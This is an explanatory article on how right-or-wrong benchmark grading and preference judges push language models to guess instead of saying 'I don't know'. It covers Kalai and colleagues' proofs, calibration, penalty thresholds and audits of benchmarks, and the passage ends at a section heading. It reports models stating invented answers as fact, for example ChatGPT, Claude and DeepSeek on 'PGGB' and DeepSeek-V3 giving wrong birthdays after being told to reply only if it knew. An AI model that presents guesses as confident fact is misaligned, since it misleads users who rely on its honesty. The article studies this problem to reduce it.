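# How benchmark scoring affects the confidence and style of language model answers

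## How language models are scored and what counts as a confident answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers and developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A common rule is binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In other benchmarks, a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Both kinds of scoring may affect how readily models guess and how sure they sound when they do.

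The main worry is hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from November 2025, when the team, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked three popular systems what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to provide an answer. The plainest form is "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues also count a request for more context.

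### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text and adjusts the model to give a high probability to each token (often a piece of a word) that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion adjustable parameters, went through 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining.

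According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model in pretraining sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false, and has to approximate their overall pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so errors about it don't disappear in the same way.

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to behave like a helpful assistant. Post-training is the further training that gives it this tendency. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers, of which there were about 2.25 million for the larger reasoning version of Olmo 3. They then often train it on preferences. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how labellers compare answers to the same prompt and how their rankings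 become the training signal. Labellers can't judge every answer the model produces during training, so developers use the judgements they have to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives higher scores to the sort of answer labellers chose. The training procedure then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The labeller can also be a language model. A model that grades or compares other models' answers is called an automated judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness built from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs whose scores clearly differed.

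Developers can train a language model without a reward model when a program can check the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifiable reward is a training reward based on checking the final answer, usually as right or wrong. For mathematics, the checker that Ettinger and colleagues use returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

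The Olmo procedure draws several answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while five wrong answers and one "I don't know" earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer ends up at +0.75 and becomes more likely. The wrong answers and the abstention all end up at −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight score 0, the procedure discards the group, because equal rewards provide no training signal. Problems the model can't solve at all therefore don't directly make abstention more or less likely.

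### Two kinds of score

Most well-known benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. SimpleQA, for instance, consists of 4,326 short factual questions. Programming benchmarks work similarly, but they use a set of tests instead of an answer key, and the code either passes or fails. Leaderboards rank models by one such score or an average of several.

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and a request for a cover letter has none, so benchmarks for such tasks compare answers instead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Simply counting wins would overrate a model that had faced weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns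 each system a strength *s* and puts the chance that A beats B at *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). A system of strength 3 should beat a system of strength 1 three times in four. AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in the Olmo 3 suite, replaces the visitors with an automated judge and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons won.

Binary grading gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. When models are scored by win rate, an abstention can win if the judge prefers it to the rival answer. The result depends on the judge's preferences, which may favor confident wording.

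### How a score can change a model

Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so the results can affect models only through what developers do with them. Developers can use results in four main ways: as training rewards, to choose data and methods, to decide which version to release, and for publicity. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The most direct way to bring benchmark scoring into training is to use the score, or something of the same form, as the reward. The 1-or-0 checkers in Olmo 3 and the accuracy rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* both apply binary grading during training. To train a reward model, DeepSeek also had an automated judge compare answers using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of Arena-style requests. Training and testing share the scoring rule, but the questions are normally different. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, filtered out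 post-training data that overlapped heavily with their evaluation sets.

Developers also use scores to choose data and methods. *DataDecide* (2025) calls the choice between pretraining datasets one of the most impactful decisions in development, and studies how well small models' results on ten tasks predict which dataset is best for a larger model. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), developers usually train small models on each candidate dataset and rank the datasets by benchmark accuracy or next-word loss. At a later stage of training, the Olmo 3 team tried reinforcement learning on its smaller model with and without a preceding round of preference training. Benchmark scores averaged 74.1 with the preference round and 71.9 without it, and the team kept it.

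Some of this selection does not reward guessing. Very small models score close to chance on many benchmarks, so their accuracy is useless for decisions. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability these models gave to the reference answer, which rises smoothly and gives no extra credit for a lucky guess. Training on data similar to the test can also raise scores substantially. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a training mix from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

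A developer then has to decide which version to release. In the imitation and preference stages, the Olmo 3 team picked candidate checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by their results on the evaluation suite, then tried each with informal "vibe-test" questions. The two kinds of score can disagree. A longer run of reinforcement learning raised the flagship's result on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. The team released the model from the longer run as its new flagship.

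Singh and colleagues report that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the release of Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies publish only their best result. Several of these researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but their statistical argument doesn't depend on their affiliation. If each variant's score contains some random error, the highest of 27 scores will tend to overstate the quality of the model behind it.

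Publicity is the least firmly established of these routes, because the step from wanting a good headline to building a model that guesses more is an inference. Companies do advertise scores. Kalai and colleagues cite the document Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lists results on several accuracy benchmarks, and note that developers often present SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, although its creators did not intend that use. Singh and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's enormous influence on the press and the industry. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

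Kalai and colleagues go further, writing that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", but they cite nothing for this. Olmo 3 supports this claim for one open project, but it can't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google choose between checkpoints. Even if developers select on a score, proving that this made their models more confident would take an experiment that changes only the scoring rule.

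### Four things that people call confidence

An experiment on how scoring affects confidence has to define confidence, which can mean at least four things. A model can answer when it could have abstained. It can use words that express certainty or doubt, including hedges such as "probably", which give an answer but mark it as uncertain. It can report a number, such as "60% sure". Its answer can also be fluent or long, which readers may take as a sign of knowledge.

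One example question is "In what year was Alan Turing born?" The correct answer is 1912. Each of the four model replies below gives a wrong year or no year.

| Reply | Gives an answer? | Wording | Reported number | Binary grade | Grade if the year had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1914." | Yes | No sign of doubt | None | 0 | 1 |
| "Probably 1914, but I'm not certain." | Yes | Hedge | None | 0 | 1 |
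| "1914. I am 60% sure." | Yes | Doubt only in the number | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | No | Admits ignorance | None | 0 | 0 |

Whether the year is right or wrong, a binary grader that looks only at the year gives the first three replies all the same grade, so adding a hedge or a percentage doesn't affect the score. Such grading can influence only whether a model answers or abstains. Evidence that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing therefore doesn't by itself show that it makes models sound surer.

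A more fluent version of the first reply would be "Alan Turing was born in 1914 in Maida Vale, London, to Julius and Ethel Turing." It makes the same error and claims no more certainty, but the true details around the false year make it look better informed. Length can mislead an automated judge even in mathematics, where Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. To address this problem, DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across its 66,000 pairs.

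Whether a reply counts as a hedge or an abstention depends on the grader. The instructions for the automated grader in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. Under those instructions, the second Turing reply could be classified either way. A reply can also express caution about the question but state a false answer without hedging. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB began by noting that the letters "can stand for different things depending on context", then gave its invented expansion as one of the most common meanings.

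Hallucination counts are similarly loose. Under the definition above, "1914" is a hallucination, while "probably 1914" is arguably just a mistake because it doesn't present the year as fact. But both OpenAI and Kalai et al. treat the share of incorrect answers on SimpleQA as the hallucination rate, so they also count hedged answers that the grader marks as incorrect.

### Calibration

When a model reports its confidence as a number, that number can be checked against how often the model is right, which isn't possible with words alone. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, actual or stated, matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

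A model's average stated confidence can match its accuracy even when the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model says "90%" on 100 questions and "50%" on another 100, and gets 70 right in each group. Its average stated confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but it is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second. Kalai and colleagues use a weather forecaster to illustrate two tests of calibration. The minimal test is whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The stricter test, which they take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration error is usually measured by averaging the size of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. For the model above, it would be 20 points.

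The definition covers both the probability that a model assigns internally to a piece of text, which pretraining tends to calibrate, and the percentage that the model writes in its reply. The written percentage is itself generated text and may not match the internal probability. A hedge such as "probably" is harder to check than either, because somebody must first decide what frequency it stands for.

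Good calibration also doesn't rule out false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong but has zero calibration error because it gives every answer 0% confidence. If a model were always right and still reported 0%, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration error. Kalai and colleagues argue that for many uses, a model would do better to withhold answers it has so little confidence in, particularly when the reader is likely to ignore the warning.

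## Theory: why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made the mathematical case that scoring encourages guessing. They published it as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and, in revised form, in *Nature* in April 2026. They prove two separate results. The first is that under binary grading, a model that maximizes its expected score never abstains. The second is that a model that fits its pretraining text well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none, whatever benchmarks developers use later.

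### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The preprint compares models to students in an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. A student who guesses can't do worse than one who leaves the question blank, and will sometimes do better.

The proof uses expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Each question has a finite list of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. The grader gives 1 to at least one reply and 0 to the rest, including all abstentions. The model is given these rules but not told which reply is correct.

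1. An abstention gets 0 whichever reply is correct, so its expected score is 0.
2. Any other reply gets 1 or 0, so its expected score equals the probability that it is correct.
3. At least one of these other replies is correct, so their probabilities add up to at least 1. The list is finite, so at least one probability must be above 0.
4. The most probable reply therefore has an expected score above 0, which is more than any abstention has.

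If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday and all 365 dates are equally likely, guessing one has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. As OpenAI points out, access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a wrong guess still scores no lower than "I don't know".

The preprint also describes two hypothetical models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. B matches A on every question that A answers and gains a few more points from its guesses, so it scores higher on accuracy.

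The proof holds only if the grader gives no credit for abstaining and some other reply is correct. It therefore doesn't cover questions whose right answer is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues mention a bias test with such questions, including one that describes two people running from an explosion and asks which of them planted the bomb. Such tests are exceptions, and nearly all of the ten well-known evaluations the team surveyed used binary grading.

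### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right and *L* the number of points it loses for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer when

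*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Binary grading has *L* = 0 and so *t* = 0, which means that any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. To find the penalty for a chosen threshold, the formula becomes *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but that is a slip. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

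A benchmark can create the same incentive without subtracting points, by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from every score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3, so this scheme always ranks models in the same order as one that subtracts 3 points for an error.

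This threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an example instead of risking an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule using a loss of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and *c* for a rejection. The system should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. On an exam with penalties, an abstention earns 1 point less than a correct answer and an error earns 1 + *L* points less. Scaling these losses so that an error counts as 1 gives *c* = 1/(1 + *L*), so 1 − *c* equals the threshold *t* above.

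*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If *c* is 0.2, a system needs to determine only whether its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the figure is 88% or 96%. A language model could therefore follow the rule without producing a reliable percentage for each answer, as long as it could sort questions into those above and below the threshold.

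Poor sorting lowers the score, though. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule assumes a system's confidence scores are the true probabilities, and isn't appropriate when the system has only estimated them from data. A language model's confidence is always an estimate. If an overconfident model estimates a 60% chance of being right when the real chance is 40%, it will answer when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

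### A worked example

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is 95% likely to be right on each of 60 questions and 20% likely to be right on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it can expect 57 correct answers from the easier group and 8 from the harder one, for a total of 65 right and 35 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it can expect 57 right and 3 wrong.

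| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Score when answering all 100 | Score when abstaining on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −40 | 48 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model scores 8 points higher than the cautious one. Its 8 extra correct answers come with 32 extra errors, which do not lower its accuracy score. More than a third of the guessing model's answers are wrong, compared with one in twenty of the cautious model's, but a leaderboard that reports accuracy would still rank the guessing model first.

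The two strategies tie at *L* = 0.25, where the penalties for the 32 extra errors cancel the 8 points gained by guessing. The threshold is then 0.2, the model's chance of being right on the harder questions. The same penalty makes blind guessing worthless on a multiple-choice exam with five options, because a guess there also has a one-in-five chance of being right. A small penalty can therefore remove the advantage of wild guesses, but the penalty must exceed 1.5 to discourage a model from answering when it is 60% sure.

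A penalty can also be too high to be useful. Once *L* passes 19, the threshold exceeds 95%, and the model would score best by abstaining on all 100 questions, including the 60 it nearly always gets right.

### Why pretraining produces errors without any benchmark

The scoring argument explains why a model would give a doubtful answer instead of abstaining. The pretraining result concerns an earlier stage, and Kalai and colleagues prove it under ideal conditions, with error-free training text.

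They divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and then compare writing text with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label a given text as one or the other. Half of the test examples are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task with a simple cutoff. If *E* is the number of possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. With *V* as the number of valid texts, the result is

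share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes on Is-It-Valid) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and their total probability in the training data.

The factor of 2 follows from considering each kind of labelling mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/*E*. The test includes each error with a probability of only 1/(2*E*), so the error is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. If the model labels a valid text as an error, it gives that text too low a probability. A calibrated model still produces low-probability texts, taken together, about as often as the training data contain them. Valid texts can make up very little of that output, at most *V*/*E*,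 so nearly all of the rest must be errors.

Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number would reduce the pretraining loss, and training normally finds such simple improvements. *V*/*E* is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The remaining factor is how well a model can tell valid texts from errors, which is easy for spelling and impossible for a birthday it has never seen.

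For facts that follow no pattern, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a more concrete bound. A base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

Facts seen once matter because their share of the training data estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the data don't contain. This kind of estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 15 of them are the only one of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 15%. Kalai and colleagues then point out that training can't depend on answers that never appear in the data. Those answers could just as well be chosen at random after training has finished, so the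 model does no better than a coin toss at labelling them. It is wrong about them half the time, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives the whole share of unseen facts.

The full bound has some further terms. With *s* for the share of facts seen once, *N* for the number of training examples and *E* now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the share of errors is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

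*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For birthdays with *s* = 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18% with 100 million training examples but only about 8% with one million, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data. The paper also describes a calibrated model that nearly matches the bound. It memorizes every answer in the data. For questions whose answers it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20%.

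Several of the theorem's assumptions are strong. Each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. Birthdays come close to meeting these conditions, but nationalities don't, because a person's name gives clues to their nationality. The questions must also come from the same distribution as the training data, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They expect error rates to be higher when this assumption fails, but the theorem doesn't prove that. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once in training, and calibration.

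The bound also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. References to books and articles usually appear many times online, so few should be facts seen once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such facts. They found a similar weakness when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, probably in part because models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

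The theorem involves only the training text and the model's probabilities, so it would hold even if nobody ever graded a model. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also traces guessing to pretraining, on the grounds that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. That describes binary grading better than pretraining, where the loss punishes misplaced confidence. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives an average penalty of 5.9, while putting 90% on one date and spreading the rest evenly gives about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favors the even spread, but the model still has to pick one date when it produces text, and that date is almost always wrong.

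Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, according to the preprint. Its example is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise prints "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it would be very badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Post-training can make a language model more like this program, though it then predicts text somewhat less well. Whether developers push it that far depends partly on which answers score well.

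### From the best strategy to a trained model

The scoring proof shows which strategy is best for a test, but a trained model may not follow it. To predict model behaviour from the proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that training and selection push models toward higher expected scores. This is reasonable when the training reward is itself binary, but even then the pressure is uneven.

The Olmo 3 procedure shows why, because it discards any group of answers with equal rewards. If a group has one abstention and seven attempts, each with a 20% chance of being right, at least one attempt will be right 79% of the time, and training will then make the abstention less likely. If the question is about an unknown birthday, at least one attempt will be right in only about 2% of groups. Guessing is the best strategy in both cases according to the proof, but this training would teach it mainly on questions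 that the model sometimes gets right. The model might then also start guessing on questions it has almost no chance of getting right, although the proof doesn't establish that.

The assumption has some direct support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the training reward for "I don't know" shifts the balance between accuracy and hallucination. But OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declines to answer most SimpleQA questions when its instructions don't mention scoring, which no model would do if its training had maximized only accuracy. Developers evidently train for other things as well. The theory is best read as describing one pressure among several, and experiments have to measure how strong that pressure is.

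### An incentive to guess and an incentive to sound sure

The proof explains guessing better than it explains an assertive tone, because hedging doesn't change the score when only the final answer is graded. The preprint limits its subject to "the top-level decision of what is said".

Binary grading discourages vagueness, which is one form of caution. OpenAI contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the model knows only the season, the vague answer is more honest and more likely to be true, but a grader that requires an exact date gives it 0. Leaving out a detail or asking the user to clarify the question also scores 0. This pressure would make a model's answers more specific than its knowledge justifies, and readers may well take specific answers for confident ones.

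Hedged answers can also lose points if the grader sometimes mistakes them for abstentions. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right and the grader treats one hedged answer in ten as an abstention. The unhedged answer has an expected score of 0.60 and the hedged one 0.54. These grading errors create an incentive to sound sure, which disappears if the grader reads hedges correctly.

Graders that respond to style could give models a stronger incentive to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the absence of abstention to binary grading, and separately argues that models trained against reward models learn to maximize "perceived confidence and fluency" because these correlate with reward. If that is right, replacing binary grading with error penalties would reduce guessing but could leave the assertive tone unchanged. A model could abstain on every question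 below the confidence threshold and still state its remaining answers, some of them wrong, without any sign of doubt.

### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

A penalty for errors can improve a model's choices only if something in the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. In *Incentives or Ontology?* (December 2025), a direct reply to the OpenAI preprint, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that models contain nothing that does this.

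Ackermann and Emanuilov start from the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer learns which tokens tend to occur together, and it has no access to the world that the text describes. It gives a continuation a low probability when similar text was rare in training. The fact might be missing from the data, the data might be contradictory, or the wording might just be unusual, and they argue that all of these produce the same weak signal. "I don't know" is then one more phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. Rewarding abstention would make the phrase more common without making it appear in the right places, because the model can't detect them. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination.

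Their evidence is their own "Licensing Oracle", which compares a model's claims with a structured database and makes the model abstain when it can't confirm them. It let no false answers through on two datasets, one about American rivers and one about philosophers. Without the check, the model still gave false answers, even after prompting or further training to abstain. This is good evidence that external checks work where a reliable database exists, but little evidence of what the model itself can detect, because a filter that passes only confirmed claims would block false answers from any model, even one that answered at random.

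The two sides also agree that next-word prediction produces false statements even without benchmarks. They disagree about whether rewards can teach a model to withhold those statements. By Chow's rule, a model can learn to do so using only a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, without a concept of ignorance or a way to verify facts.

There is evidence that models can hold back an answer. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and models can produce it on request. In a test with 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have abstained. Both models also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered, but they still distinguished the two kinds of question far better than chance.

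Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested whether a model's internal scores differ between answerable and unanswerable questions before it writes anything. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of both kinds. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. For each question, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

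The models didn't make full use of this signal, and still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones made it less likely, but often by too little. The team then trained a small separate program on the activity of these components. Its decisions about when to abstain were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own leaning, and it abstained unnecessarily less often. This improvement shows that the model contained useful information about which questions it could answer.

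This doesn't settle the matter, because the prompt shows when a passage is missing but not when a memory is. The birthday example is closer to what Ackermann and Emanuilov have in mind. The OpenAI team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model failed to abstain, but the disagreement between its answers was a sign that it didn't have the answer. In a later experiment with four leading models, Kalai and colleagues found that abstaining whenever two answers to the same question disagreed reduced errors but also lost some correct answers.

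The best evidence for the objection comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They gave two open models 12,293 prompts about facts, such as the city where a person was born. To sort the wrong answers by how they arose, they blocked the model's access to the name in the prompt and measured how much its prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more strongly than correct answers did on average. An example would be that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that the training text often mentions alongside him. They called the error unassociated if it depended on the name less, as when a model places an unknown Brenda Johnston in Portland.

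Existing detection methods separated the unassociated errors of Llama 3, one of the two models, from its correct answers quite well, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. A model that the team trained to refuse did so in 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

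This supports Ackermann and Emanuilov on false associations but contradicts them on missing knowledge, their main example. Of Llama 3's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated. The proportion was lower for well-known subjects, about 71% in the most popular group, so if people mostly ask about famous topics, a larger share of the errors they see would be ones that a model can't detect.

In the worked example, suppose that 10 of the 40 harder questions trigger a false association, so that the model is 95% confident in its answers to them but right only 20% of the time. At a penalty of 3, it will answer those 10 and abstain on the other 30. It can expect 59 right and 11 wrong, for a score of 26. It would score 48 if it knew its own limits perfectly, and −40 if it answered everything. The penalty still prevents 24 of the 35 errors the model would make by answering everything, but raising it to 9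 or even 18 would not prevent any more, because the model's confidence in the false associations is above those thresholds too.

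## Audits: what current benchmarks award for "I don't know"

The incentive to guess matters in practice only if binary grading is common. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and concluded that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gives a little. They based this on the scoring rules and didn't test it by submitting abstentions.

### How the team chose ten benchmarks

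The team began with four public leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Two of these combine existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, the flagship leaderboard of a Stanford evaluation project, uses five, one for each ability its maintainers wanted to cover. In choosing them, the maintainers considered whether leading models were already close to full marks and how recent, clear, widely adopted and reproducible each benchmark was. The Open LLM Leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, averaged six. Its updates stopped in 2025, but the team included it because it had been influential.

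Three benchmarks appear on both lists, so together the lists contain eight different benchmarks. The other two of the ten, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each have their own leaderboard. Developers pay attention to these benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, had published results on six of the ten or on close variants.

The selection leaves out Chatbot Arena, which Singh and colleagues describe as enormously influential. The audit therefore mainly covers benchmarks that grade correctness, and shows little about those where people vote for the answer they prefer.

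### What each benchmark gives for an abstention

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
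| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | Tests pass or fail | None |
| IFEval | Writing to exact instructions | Check of each instruction | None intended |
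| WildBench | Requests from real users | Automated judge, 1 to 10 | Low |

How IFEval would score "I don't know" is slightly uncertain. One of its prompts asks for a summary of more than 300 words with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. "I don't know" would meet only the no-comma requirement. Kalai and colleagues think a grader could conceivably accept an abstention as adequate, but probably wouldn't.

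WildBench gives "I don't know" more credit than the other benchmarks do, but it may encourage guessing even more strongly. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An abstention would probably get a 3 or 4, so a helpful-looking answer with invented details could beat it. Under binary grading, a wrong guess only ties with "I don't know". This is the team's reading of WildBench's instructions, and a judge might apply them differently.

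Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions and reports calibration error as well as accuracy. At the time of the audit, every reported accuracy was below 30% and most models had a calibration error above 70%, so readers could see that the models were badly overconfident. But the main score is accuracy, so a model gains nothing on it by answering "I don't know".

Several of these benchmarks also use automated judges, which sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, so a guess's expected score is slightly higher than its chance of being right.

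### The value of a blind guess

How much a model gains by guessing depends on the question format. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) compares four older benchmarks. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, both offer four options. A model that picks one at random scores 0.25 per question on average, while an abstention earns 0. A model that knows 60% of the answers would score 60% by abstaining on the rest and about 70% by guessing.

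HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems. Neither is multiple choice, so a blind guess has almost no chance of being correct. All four benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but it is much weaker when a model has no idea what to write.

Errors in the answer key make caution look even worse. Ravikumar cites a review of MMLU that found mistakes in 6.49% of questions overall and in 57% of those on virology. On a mislabelled question, binary grading gives 1 to a model that repeats the labeller's mistake and 0 to a model that abstains or gives the true answer. Ravikumar understates the problem by saying that abstaining scores the same as repeating the mistake.

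### Which benchmarks developers still report

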